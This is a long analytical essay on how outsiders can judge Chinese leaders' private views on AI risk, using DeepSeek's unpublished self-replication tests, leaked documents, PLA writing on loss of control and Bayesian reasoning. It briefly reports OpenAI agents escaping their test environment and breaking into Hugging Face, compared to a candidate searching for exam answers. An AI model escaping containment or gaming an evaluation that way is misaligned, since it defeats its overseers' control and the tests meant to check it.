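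Liang's ambitions are not necessarily those of the state. He met Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, in early 2025, but what he told them about AGI isn't public. In Thompson's interviews, Matt Sheehan says that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. He says American observers tend to ask whether each new result means AGI is close, while China's leaders judge the evidence without that conclusion in mind.

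### Tests without published results

The South China Morning Post reported in 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek tests its models for dangerous capabilities without publishing the results. Chang and Hsiao say in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that the scope and timing of the tests are unknown and that attempts to get a comment from the company failed. A version of the story republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the tests covered self-replication and cyberattacks.

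If the report is right, somebody at DeepSeek thought it worth checking whether its models could copy themselves, though nothing said at the investor meeting suggested this. Testing would also fit the company's public commitments. According to Singer and colleagues, DeepSeek was one of seventeen Chinese companies that signed safety commitments, which an industry alliance drew up under the industry ministry's guidance. The company's public position differs from its private one in that it has not published the test results.

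The state doesn't forbid all such publications. In February 2026 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which assesses self-replication, deception, cyberattacks, manipulation and uncontrolled AI research. But a research laboratory gains a reputation by publishing bad news about AI models, while a company that published the same news about its own product would give its regulator a reason to intervene and its foreign critics something to quote.

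Chinese regulators could ask DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, for its models' results on tests of self-replication. If they have, some officials already know those results, while foreign governments have to guess.

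## Cases where the internal record later came out

No internal assessment of long-term AI risk is public, but officials' private statements on other subjects have come out, either through leaks or because the Party later published them. In four cases, outsiders can compare what officials said in private with what the public heard at about the same time. One case concerns an epidemic, two concern the Party's ideology, and one concerns economic statistics.

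### COVID-19, day by day

In the second week of January 2020, Wuhan was reporting 41 patients with a new kind of pneumonia, and said it had identified all of them before 3 January. Hundreds more were already appearing in hospitals in Wuhan and across the country. According to the Associated Press's *China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (2020), which drew on internal documents, the national Center for Disease Control registered no new cases from local officials between 5 and 17 January. On 2 January, national television had reported that eight doctors had been punished for spreading rumours. On 13 January, Thailand reported a case in a woman who had travelled from Wuhan.

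On Tuesday 14 January Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a memo of the meeting, he called the epidemic "the most severe challenge since SARS in 2003" and "likely to develop into a major public health event". The memo described spread between people as "possible" and the risk as high because of holiday travel, and it included an instruction for every locality to prepare for a pandemic. Ma was passing on instructions from Xi, as well as from the premier and a vice premier, but the memo doesn't specify what they were.

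On Wednesday the CDC began its highest level of emergency response, without announcing it, and assigned its leaders to 14 working groups. The commission also sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions on finding suspected cases, opening fever clinics and wearing protective gear. The instructions were marked "not to be publicly disclosed".

Public statements that day were milder. Wuhan's health commission said it had no clear evidence of spread between people. It could not rule out limited spread but thought the risk of continued spread was low, as reported in Sixth Tone's *Human Transmission of Wuhan Pneumonia 'Cannot Be Ruled Out'*. Li Qun, who ran the CDC's emergency center, told state television that "the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission is low". That same day, the CDC had put him in charge of a group drawing up emergency plans. On Thursday, Wang's *Wuhan enhances virus monitoring*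 (2020) repeated the Wuhan commission's message in China Daily.

Officials then looked harder for cases, and Wuhan added 4 on 17 January, 17 on the 18th and 136 on the 19th. One of the city's best hospitals held an emergency meeting on the 18th and told its staff to isolate patients strictly. That same week, Wuhan hosted a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and millions of holiday travellers began passing through the city.

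Xi first commented publicly on the virus on 20 January, saying that the outbreak "must be taken seriously". Zhong Nanshan, a leading epidemiologist, announced on national television that the virus passed from person to person. The AP calculated from the internal documents and experts' later estimates that more than 3,000 people had caught it during the six days since the teleconference.

The AP got the documents from an anonymous source in the medical field, and two people in public health who knew about the teleconference confirmed their contents. Some of the memo had already appeared in a public notice in February, without the key details.

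### What officials hid and what they didn't know

The private and public wording was quite close on whether the virus spread between people. Officials called it "possible" in the memo, and the Wuhan commission said publicly that it could not rule it out. Two teams of experts sent from Beijing had found no clear sign of it, and on 14 January a World Health Organization official also said there was no sustained spread. This part of the public line probably reflects real uncertainty.

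The system itself caused some of the uncertainty, however. Doctors were afraid to report cases, and the rules required a laboratory in Beijing to sequence a sample before a case could be confirmed. On 12 January a team in Shenzhen confirmed the virus in six members of one family. The team's leader says he told CDC branches at every level, but the cases did not appear in the CDC's internal figures. Leaders in Beijing were themselves working from bad information, as sometimes happens on other subjects.

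Uncertainty can't explain why officials didn't disclose their own assessment of the outbreak or their response to it. They knew they had compared it to SARS and told the provinces to prepare for a pandemic. Li Qun may have sincerely believed that sustained spread was unlikely, but viewers would have taken his reassurance differently if they had known that his agency was on its highest alert. Other attempts at control came earlier. *Toxic*, a later Associated Press investigation, found that as early as 6 January, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus.

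Experts disagree about how much blame officials deserve for the six-day delay. Zuo-Feng Zhang, an epidemiologist in Los Angeles, told the AP that earlier action might have saved Wuhan's medical system from collapse. Ray Yip, who once headed the American CDC's office in China, thought the delay was "not unreasonable" and said officials had acted correctly even if they hadn't said the right thing. Benjamin Cowling of the University of Hong Kong pointed out that health officials who raise the alarm too early lose credibility.

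Chinese officials deny concealing information. The National Health Commission told the AP that it had called the teleconference because of the Thai case and the coming holiday, and that China had published information openly and on time. Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said he had not seen the AP's story, but that people who accused China of lacking transparency were "unjust and insulting to the great sacrifices" of its people, according to the ministry's transcript.

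Two months later, the State Council Information Office's *Fighting Covid-19* (2020) gave the Chinese government's own account of the teleconference. It says the commission warned of "great uncertainty" about the disease, asked for more research on how it spread, and said that further spread could not be ruled out. This may well be accurate, since the memo also contains doubts, but it leaves out the comparison with SARS. The government had not hidden the meeting itself, which appears in an official timeline carried by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Someone who followed only official sources could eventually have learned that the meeting took place and what arrangements it made, but not how bad Ma thought things were.

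### What the leadership chose to release

Xi told the Politburo's Standing Committee on 3 February that on 7 January, a week before the teleconference, he had set requirements for controlling the disease. Qiushi published the speech twelve days later, and an English text followed as Xi's *Remarks on Novel Coronavirus Response* (2020). Time (2020) noted that state media reports on 7 January had not included any remarks by Xi on the virus.

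The leadership apparently released Xi's speech on the virus outbreak to show that it had acted decisively from the start, according to PBS's *Xi's early involvement in virus outbreak raises questions*. But the speech led people to ask why he had not warned them sooner. Xi doesn't say in it what he required on 7 January, so outsiders still can't tell whether he was already alarmed or had given a routine order about a local problem.

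The speech is also not especially frank. Xi told his colleagues that all the Central Committee's judgements about the epidemic had been accurate, less than a month after the CDC had been registering no new cases. He may have said this at the meeting, or an editor may have added it later. Either way, a text from a closed meeting can contain as much self-praise as a newspaper article.

One sign of official alarm was public at the time. On 14 January, the day of the teleconference, a commission of ministries, Party departments and the military began a nationwide campaign to clean up markets and teach people habits that prevent infection. It went unnoticed abroad because it never mentioned the coronavirus and few foreigners had heard of the commission, according to *China's Mid-January 2020 'Patriotic Health Campaign'*, a study on the University of Glasgow's website. Even a foreigner who noticed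 it might have thought it routine, since the commission exists to run hygiene campaigns.

### Document No. 9

On 22 April 2013 the General Office of the Central Committee sent a notice on ideology to provincial authorities, ministries and army headquarters. It was the ninth such paper that year, so people call it Document No. 9. The leadership had approved it and did not intend it for the public.

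ChinaFile's *Document 9* (2013) lists seven "false ideological trends": constitutional democracy, universal values, civil society, free-market economics, Western ideas of journalism, "historical nihilism" (roughly, condemning the Party's past), and doubts about whether China is still socialist. It describes a "complicated, intense struggle" against Western forces and dissidents, and orders officials to give incorrect views no outlet.

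Mingjing, a Chinese-language publisher outside mainland China, released the full text of Document No. 9 on 19 August 2013, according to Global Voices' *Leaked Chinese Document Warns Against the Evils of Western Values* (2013). Censors were already removing discussion of it from social media. The authorities later detained the journalist Gao Yu for revealing a secret paper, and her lawyer all but acknowledged that the paper was Document No. 9, according to Washington Examiner's *Forbidden Thoughts*. Her detention is further evidence that the text is genuine.

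Foreigners did not know at first how much weight to give the notice. ChinaFile's editors wrote that autumn that it might express the view of one faction or of the whole central leadership. But the public evidence was consistent with the notice. Xi had signalled reluctance about political reform, and a crackdown on human rights lawyers, academics and news outlets had followed the notice.

Ten years later the same office was openly giving similar orders. In February 2023 it told legal scholars and teachers to resist "erroneous Western views" of constitutional government, the separation of powers and judicial independence, which Document No. 9 had attacked under its first heading. ChinaFile's *Document 9, 10 Years Later* (2023) also finds that control of the media, hostility to independent civil society and the Party's monopoly on history became major themes of Xi's rule. The leaked text was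 blunter and more detailed than the public line of 2013, but someone who had believed the public line would not have been badly wrong about where Xi was heading.

### Xi's speech of January 2013

On 5 January 2013, seven weeks after becoming general secretary, Xi addressed the new Central Committee behind closed doors. That evening, Xinhua's *Xi reiterates adherence to socialism with Chinese characteristics* (2013) reported that he had urged members to uphold "socialism with Chinese characteristics", the Party's name for its system, and had warned them of dangers and risks. His first book later included a summary of the speech. In 2019 Qiushi published a much longer version, which Tanner Greer translated in Palladium's *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019).

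The summary is available in English as Xi's *Uphold and Develop Socialism with Chinese Characteristics*. It contains nearly all the doctrine, including that China's system is "socialism and nothing else", that nobody may use the periods before and after 1978 to discredit each other, and that officials should be ready to give their lives for communist ideals. The ban on using one period to discredit the other also appears in Document No. 9, so outsiders could find one of the leaked document's main complaints in a book that Beijing was promoting abroad.

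The summary omits most of Xi's reasons. In the longer version, titled *Issues Concerning Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* in the official English translation, Xi argues that the Soviet Union fell partly because its Party repudiated Lenin and Stalin, after which its organisations stopped working and its troops stopped obeying. He expects capitalism to die out eventually, but tells the Central Committee that developed Western countries will dominate the economy, science, technology and military affairs "for a long time", and that China must prepare for both cooperation and rivalry with them.

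A foreigner who read only the summary would have understood Xi's ideology but not his estimate of his rivals' strength. The summary keeps a general warning that the Party will face greater risks and must prepare for danger in times of peace. Xi's published remarks to the Politburo on AI in April 2025 are equally general. Editors may have cut a franker passage, or he may never have said anything more specific.

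### What outsiders gain from late publication

When the Party publishes a fuller text years later, outsiders can compare it with the earlier version to see what kinds of material the editors removed. In Xi's case, the editors removed diagnoses, comparisons and fears, and kept instructions. Knowing what they removed is more useful than knowing what the old text said, because editors may cut today's summaries in the same way.

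Even the fuller text is not a transcript. Palladium warns that outsiders don't know what changed between 2013 and 2019, and the official English edition describes its longer text as "part of the speech". The 2019 publication date can also mislead, because an official collection of Party documents had already included a text of the speech in 2014. The Party chose to give the speech prominence in 2019, which Palladium takes as a sign that leaders thought it relevant to that year's problems.

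Xi's private comments on AI may surface in the same way. In 2023 the Party's Institute of Party History and Literature published an anthology of 1,031 passages by Xi for officials to study. The compilers took them from more than 410 texts, including instructions and comments on reports, and said in the preface that some had never been public. A future volume could contain a comment Xi wrote on a report about loss of control. But it would probably be a few sentences long, and the compilers would have chosen it to suit policy at the time.

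### Li Keqiang at dinner

On 12 March 2007, Li Keqiang, then Party secretary of Liaoning province and later China's premier, had dinner with the American ambassador, Clark Randt. In 2010, WikiLeaks released Randt's confidential cable about the dinner, along with thousands of others. Scoop reproduced it in *Fifth Generation Star Li Keqiang Discusses Domestic Challenges, Trade Relations with Ambassador*.

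According to the passage quoted by Marketplace (2010), Li told Randt that figures for gross domestic product (GDP) were "man-made" and therefore unreliable. To judge Liaoning's economy, he looked at electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans. He called all other figures, especially GDP, "for reference only" (AFP's *Top Chinese official says some economic data man-made* (2010)). Meanwhile, the government kept publishing GDP figures as its main measure of growth.

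Li trusted the cargo figures because railways charge by weight, and the loan figures because banks charge interest. He preferred numbers tied to actual payments, much as outsiders give more weight to actions that require some sacrifice than to statements that require none. According to Fortune's *The ABCs of PRC GDP* (2018), The Economist later combined his three measures into a "Li Keqiang index", so foreigners were using a Chinese leader's private method to check his government's public statistics.

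The cable is weaker evidence than the Wuhan memo. It is an American's record of a conversation, and Li may have wanted to impress the ambassador, Randt, who found him engaging. The cable shows that a senior official could privately doubt a figure his government published, but it doesn't show whether Li wrote the same thing to his superiors.

### Direction and severity

| Case | In private | In public | How it came out | Difference |
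|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, January 2020 | Worst challenge since SARS; prepare for a pandemic | Low risk of sustained spread | Leak to the AP | Private view much graver, for six days |
| Document No. 9, 2013 | Seven hostile trends that officials must suppress | Reluctance about political reform; similar orders given openly by 2023 | Leak to a publisher outside the mainland | Same direction, but harsher and more detailed in private |
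| Xi's speech, January 2013 | Soviet collapse, Western strength and a long rivalry | Loyalty to socialism and a general warning of risks | Later official publication | Same direction, but the public summary left out most of the reasoning |
| Li Keqiang, 2007 | GDP figures are "man-made" | GDP as the main measure of growth | American cable released by WikiLeaks | Private view more sceptical |

These cases suggest that Chinese public texts reveal more about the leadership's direction and ideology than about how severe it thinks a current danger is. A plausible reason is that the leadership steers officials largely through published texts, whereas it at first needed to tell only the health system to prepare for an epidemic, and could do so through a teleconference and restricted instructions.

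Applied to AI, the pattern would mean believing Beijing when it says it wants rapid development under human control, and placing much less trust in how calm or alarmed it sounds about the danger. But the pattern comes from only four cases, and two of them are not independent. Document No. 9 and Xi's speech come from the same leadership, on the same subject, within four months of each other. The contrast between ideology and danger therefore rests on roughly one example of each.

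The internal texts that come out are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose officials wrote 100 internal texts, and ten differed sharply from the public line. Leakers and reporters might bring out five of those ten, but only three of the other ninety, because few people would risk prison to leak a memo that matches the public line. Outsiders would then see a sharp difference in five texts out of eight, when the true rate was one in ten. Official releases probably understate how often internal texts differ from the public line, since the Party has little reason to publish texts that contradict what it said at the time.

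None of the four cases shows officials sounding more worried in public than in private. This could still happen without being reported, because a leaked memo in which officials were calmer than their public statements wouldn't be very newsworthy. Public exaggeration is a real possibility with AI, since Beijing has diplomatic reasons to sound worried. The cases can't show whether Xi's public remarks about AI overstate his concern.

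These cases also concern things that already existed in some form. In January 2020 officials had patients, a virus they could test for and a case abroad, and events forced them to speak publicly within a week. Nothing comparable would expose a private forecast about AI in the 2030s, so a gap between private and public views could last for years. But officials have less reason to hide a distant danger than one that might cause panic before a national holiday. Other governments have also played down immediate dangers. The AP notes that Trump ignored his own staff's warnings about the virus and dismissed it in public.

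January 2020 would be a much closer precedent for AI if a Chinese model broke out of its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Officials would then face an immediate danger with incomplete information, and would have to decide that week what to say. Foreigners might learn more from an unexplained national order for data centres to inspect their networks than from a spokesman's statements.

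## What the armed forces publish about AI risk, and what stays closed

Officers and researchers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish a great deal about AI, some of it about what can go wrong. They write often about systems that fail and sometimes about systems that could escalate a crisis. They write much less about AI that escapes its operators' control altogether. No leak comparable to the health commission's memo of January 2020 has shown what the PLA privately thinks about the dangers of AI.

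### What outsiders can read

In 2017 Xi told the PLA to speed up "intelligentization", the last of three stages in its modernization. The first stage supplies modern weapons in large numbers, the second builds networks that link them and collect their data, and the third uses AI to interpret the data and run some of the weapons. The 2019 defence white paper also discussed intelligentization, and the next five-year plan required the armed forces to accelerate all three stages together. But Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), writes in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight an "intelligentized" war and that its definitions are deliberately vague.

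The National Defense University's textbook *Science of Military Strategy* is more explicit. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, reads the 2020 edition as a turning point in doctrine because it treats AI-enabled war as the dominant form of future conflict. But officers study the textbook to learn how to think about war, and it doesn't set rules for what a missile brigade's software may do.

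Outsiders can also see what the PLA wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of public PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, covering technology for command, surveillance and targeting.

| Open text | What it can show | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| White papers and five-year plans | The official goal | The operational rules for reaching it |
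| Defence-university textbooks | How officers learn to think about future war | Command procedures, such as who must approve a strike |
| PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper | Which ideas the PLA promotes among its own troops | What commanders learned from war games |
| Military and defence-industry journals | Which faults researchers discuss | Test results for weapons in service |
| Procurement requests | What units want to buy | Whether it works |
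| Statements to the United Nations | The position China defends abroad | Any orders that put it into effect |

### Doubts about AI in Chinese journals, 2020 to 2022

Bresnick collected 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to using it. Authors affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

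These authors hoped AI would let China overtake the United States, which most of them thought was ahead. But they didn't trust the technology. They wrote that nobody could explain why a neural network recommended a particular target, and that an enemy might corrupt its training data or take over the system. China has little combat data for training because it has not fought a war in more than four decades. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy also complained that some military data still existed only on paper. Others pointed out that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

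Some also worried that humans might be unable to control AI systems completely, which could endanger society, or that losing control of a system could escalate a conflict. In these articles, loss of control mostly means a weapon or command system behaving unpredictably in battle. This is closer to the "operational loss of control" in the civilian guidelines on AI agents than to an intelligence explosion.

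Most of the scholars Bresnick cites thought that new technology could make war between major powers more likely or harder to contain. But his method favoured this result, because he searched for articles that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", then concentrated on those that discussed obstacles. Like the collections of alarming quotations from civilian scientists, the study can't show how common such worries were.

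### Did the warnings about escalation stop?

A newer study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, found much less about escalation. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and the military press.

Most of what Wang and colleagues read was about using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA Daily ran one or two articles on this every month. The writers also discussed faults, including invented answers and "information cocoons", in which a commander stops looking at anything the AI hasn't suggested. Some expected AI to make errors so unlike human ones that officers would fail to notice them. But Wang and colleagues found little about uncontrolled AI, escalation or the spread of weapons of mass destruction.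 Scholars at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology were among the exceptions. They warned that autonomous weapons might start an arms race and make a "hegemonic country", presumably the United States, readier to intervene abroad.

The two studies drew on different sources, so their findings don't show that the PLA lost interest in escalation after 2022. The RAND list includes *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Computer Engineering and Science*, where an engineer writing about drone navigation has no reason to bring up nuclear war.

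The subject does appear in international relations journals. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) describes how Chinese analysts think AI could contribute to a nuclear war. In their view, an AI system trained on poor data might misidentify what the other side is doing, and the speed of AI leaves leaders less time to check. Neither government can tell how the other's AI produces its outputs, so each has to guess what the other will do next, and one might strike first.

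Yuan's Chinese sources on these dangers mostly date from 2019 to 2022. Two of his sources from 2025 are about American military AI, which Chinese analysts fear could find the launchers and submarines China would need to retaliate after a nuclear attack. They fear an American system that works well, so a Chinese strategist could share this fear without thinking that AI might disobey humans.

Wang and colleagues offer three possible reasons for PLA researchers' silence on uncontrolled AI. The researchers may not be interested or may not appreciate the danger, they may discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or they may leave it to civilians. The third reason is plausible because the internet regulator's framework covers loss of control in detail, but outsiders can't tell from the silence alone which reason is correct.

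A lack of PLA articles on a subject can be misleading. In the RAND study, Wang and colleagues found none about making military AI politically reliable, although the Party clearly cares about this. They suggest that the PLA takes for granted that any AI it uses will be politically reliable. The PLA might also take for granted that humans will be able to switch its systems off, which would be a more dangerous assumption.

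### Real worry, or a request for money

The simplest explanation for the warnings is that their authors believe them. They write in Chinese for other specialists, and Bresnick thinks they are unlikely to misrepresent the technology on purpose. Criticising the PLA's abilities can also damage a career. Bresnick assumed that some authors would avoid open criticism, so he counted even a recommendation for better testing as a sign that testing was poor.

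But a recommendation for better testing can also be a request for funds. One of the 59 articles is by the vice chairman of an industry alliance for sensor makers, who says that Chinese sensors are much worse than the best foreign ones and that the state should therefore fund companies to develop better ones. Researchers at Tsinghua University described Chinese military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. A laboratory that wants a larger budget has good reason to exaggerate in this way.

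Most of the remedies in Bresnick's study involve adding something, such as data, standards or test sites. But at least one author argued that concerns about controlling military AI required restrictions on its use, and another that hard-to-explain algorithms would be risky in nuclear command or early warning. These arguments are better evidence of real worry than the many complaints about sensors, because authors who only wanted money would presumably not ask the PLA to use less AI.

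The journal articles are less likely to be meant to reassure foreigners, since they describe weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* makes a stronger sceptical argument, based on what the PLA does. It points out that Beijing is using AI to strengthen its armed forces, including models built on Llama, from the American company Meta, and concludes that Beijing has no real interest in reducing the risks.

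That goes too far, because armed forces often adopt weapons that frighten them, especially if they expect an enemy to adopt them first. The PLA's behaviour in other areas is better evidence. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* summarises an article in which Bresnick describes Chinese experts' fear of "uncontrollable" escalation, even to nuclear war. He adds that China is taking more military risks at sea, in the air and in space, while showing reluctance to manage crises responsibly with the United States. The experts may be sincere but have little influence over the commanders taking those risks.

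These authors do not openly oppose the official goal. Like the civilian experts, they generally accept it in their writing and treat unreliable AI as an obstacle to intelligentized warfare that more research could remove.

### Statements and signatures

Chinese diplomats have been more willing to endorse human control of military AI than to sign texts about it. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. But the statement included no way to check compliance, and neither leader had to give up anything he was known to want. The Party also insists on commanding the armed forces, so it would presumably want humans to make the decision even if AI were perfectly reliable.

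A year later the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against it or abstained, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. RSIS thinks these states don't want anyone to set conditions on how they use their arsenals.

China's record at the international summits on military AI is similar. In 2023 it joined more than 50 countries in endorsing the text of the first summit, in The Hague. In 2024 more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the text of the second, in Seoul, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the text, although it wasn't legally binding. RSIS counted 40 endorsements from the 85 countries that attended.

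The Chinese delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang of the Foreign Ministry, said that weapons must always remain under human control. The ministry's summary, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, also says that China "will advance military intelligentization" and be open about its policy. The promise of openness is hard to reconcile with the lack of official guidance on how the PLA intends to fight an intelligentized war.

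The ministry's summary doesn't explain why China declined to sign. According to Geopolitechs, Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang wrote that Beijing found "responsible use" too vague and thought the rules would lock in the lead of countries that had started earlier. Jin added that China was catching up quickly and needed room to develop and deploy its own systems. Jin doesn't speak for the leadership, but this last reason is franker than anything in the ministry's summary. A wish to stay ahead would similarly explain the American refusal.

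Chinese diplomats discussed military AI again at the United Nations in September 2026. Sun Lei, the deputy ambassador, urged governments to be cautious with it to avoid strategic miscalculation and an arms race, according to The Straits Times. Ambassador Fu Cong repeated this to the Security Council on 23 September, and Xinhua reports that he also opposed using military AI in indiscriminate attacks or against civilians. He said humans must always have the final say.

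Miscalculation was also one of the main fears in the Chinese journals, so the diplomats' warning has some basis in expert opinion at home. But Fu addressed it to all countries and, in Xinhua's account, didn't mention the PLA's own rules. The remark was non-binding and placed no limit on any Chinese weapon.

### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, described their agreement on military AI to CNBC in three ways, as quoted by AsiaOne. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

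The first promise would cover a drone's choice of which truck to hit, while the other two might cover only the order to start the operation. Even the first requires only that a human be involved, which is weaker than Fu's demand that humans have the final say.

China's record of the meeting contains none of the three. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report doesn't mention weapons or the armed forces. It also presents this as Xi's own view, although elsewhere it records an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries.

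The omission doesn't show that Bessent invented the agreement. Xinhua's report is short, and "always" under human control could include military use. Beijing may have preferred to avoid saying anything that sounded like a limit on the PLA. Or Xi may have made a general remark that Trump's team made more definite, since Bessent was presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. Foreigners can cite Beijing's own account of the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but so far only an American official's account of the broader agreement in Shenzhen. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the Shenzhen agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

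### From doctrine to practice

Outsiders can conclude from the open texts that the PLA wants AI to find targets and support decisions faster than people can, and that it expects an advantage over the United States if it succeeds. China's public position is that humans keep the final decision. Chinese military researchers have described many of the ways AI can fail, in enough detail that if the PLA fielded an unreliable system, ignorance of the risks would be a poor explanation.

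How the PLA uses AI is much harder to judge. Wang and colleagues found many reports of units using it to manage supplies and train soldiers. They found only conceptual discussion of using it to speed up combat decisions, with no concrete applications or published results. The PLA may not have got that far, or it may be keeping its progress secret. Bresnick points out that even PLA authors may not know about its latest systems, and those who do would be unlikely to write about them.

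Suppose an AI system on a Chinese destroyer identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile and recommends firing. An officer might have two minutes to compare the recommendation with the radar, or might have only five seconds and approve it because there is no time to check. Both cases would satisfy the rule that a human makes the final decision, although in the second the machine has in effect made it. Outsiders cannot learn from any speech or white paper which case is more typical, or what a Chinese drone does when jamming cuts it off from its operator.

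Wang and colleagues suggest watching military exercises, purchases and transfers of personnel for signs of the PLA's progress with AI. The same sources might also reveal something about how cautious it is. If the PLA sought bids for software that makes a drone return to base when it loses contact, that would be stronger evidence of concern than another article on trustworthy AI. Outsiders still wouldn't know whether the software worked, or whether commanders could turn it off.

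## How much a published text should change an outsider's estimate

When Qiushi warned in November 2026 that AI might threaten human survival, foreign readers had to decide how much to revise their view of what China's leaders believe. One sentence by an unidentified author doesn't prove what the leaders believe, but it shouldn't be dismissed as propaganda either. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, helps readers work out how much the sentence should change their estimate and see which assumptions that depends on.

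### A worked example

Let H be the hypothesis that the leadership regards loss of control as a serious long-term risk. Let E be the evidence, the appearance of the Qiushi sentence. Bayes' rule in its odds form is:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds that H is true after the outsider has seen the evidence. The right side is the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if H is true as it is if H is false.

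The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that before reading the sentence, an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that the leaders are seriously worried, which is odds of 3 to 7. If they are worried, she thinks the chance of such a sentence appearing in Qiushi by the end of 2026 is 50%, since they might prefer to keep quiet. If they aren't, she puts the chance at 25%, since an author could have other reasons to write it. The likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 25%, or 2, so her odds rise to 6 to 7 and her estimate to about 46%.

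The calculation may be easier to follow with 1,000 possible Chinas. In 300 of them the leaders are seriously worried, and the sentence appears in 150 of those. It also appears in 175 of the other 700. So the sentence appears in 325 Chinas, and the leaders are seriously worried in 150 of these, or 46%.

If the sentence had not appeared, her estimate should have fallen to about 22%, because the leaders are worried in 150 of the 675 Chinas where it is absent. She can't count the sentence as evidence of worry unless she would have counted its absence as evidence against worry. For the same reason, someone who would have taken silence as a sign of indifference has to accept the sentence as at least some evidence of worry, and can't dismiss it as mere propaganda.

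An outsider's starting estimate matters as much as her reading of the text. Two readers who both assign the text a likelihood ratio of 2 can still disagree about China, because one who began at 10% would end at 18%, and one who began at 60% would end at 75%.

Evidence can also lower the estimate. Chen Yixin's essay of September 2026 put political security first and had no heading on loss of control. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke, writing in The Straits Times, took this to mean that social stability was the main concern. But an intelligence chief might well leave out loss of control even if the Politburo worried about it. Suppose the chance of the omission was 0.6 if H is true and 0.8 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, which lowers the outsider's estimate from 46% to 39%.

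Readers also need to agree on what H means. A "serious" risk could be one that the Politburo hears about once a year, or one for which it would give up some economic growth. The first is much more probable, and the Qiushi sentence is better evidence for the first than for the second.

### Why three copies don't count three times

Suppose the outsider reads the Qiushi article on 16 November, the excerpt that the journal's website ran on 27 November, and then a translation in a newsletter. If the article has a likelihood ratio of 2, it should raise her estimate from 30% to about 46%. The excerpt and the translation should barely change that estimate, because once the article existed, each was about equally likely to appear whether or not the leaders were worried. Each therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. If she instead counted all three texts as new evidence with a ratio of 2 each,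 the combined ratio would be 8, and her estimate would rise to about 77%.

Copying is harder to notice when a text is partly new. On 24 July 2026, Qiushi's website ran a commentary in which "Zhong Yan" asked who would take the blame if AI got out of control. Zhong was writing about the OpenAI agents that had just broken into Hugging Face, and compared them to an exam candidate who leaves the room to search the teacher's office for the answers. A long passage near the end covers monitoring, early warning, emergency response and human control, and is followed by a complaint about overstretching the concept of national security. Qing Yuan's November article repeats the passage and the complaint in nearly identical words, because both writers took them from Xi's speech of 17 July. An outsider should count those passages once, as evidence about Xi.

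The two authors wrote about human survival differently. In July, Zhong attributed to Elon Musk the idea that AI might threaten it. Zhong also quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had put the chance of AI getting completely out of control at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are largely a projection of human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people considered the risk real. Four months later, Qing Yuan gave the warning about human survival directly, without attributing it to any foreigner. This change is new evidence and deserves more weight than the copied passages.

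Zhong also had a reason to write about the danger that didn't depend on leaders being worried. The commentary blamed the American preference for market-led development and presented the break-in as an example of its results. Qing Yuan's article has a similar purpose, since it argues for global rules and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China helped set up in 2026. A danger that no country can handle alone strengthens the case for such a body. The outsider therefore has good reason to put the chance that the sentence would appear even if the leadership weren't worried at 0.25, rather than close to zero.

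### Whose opinion is it?

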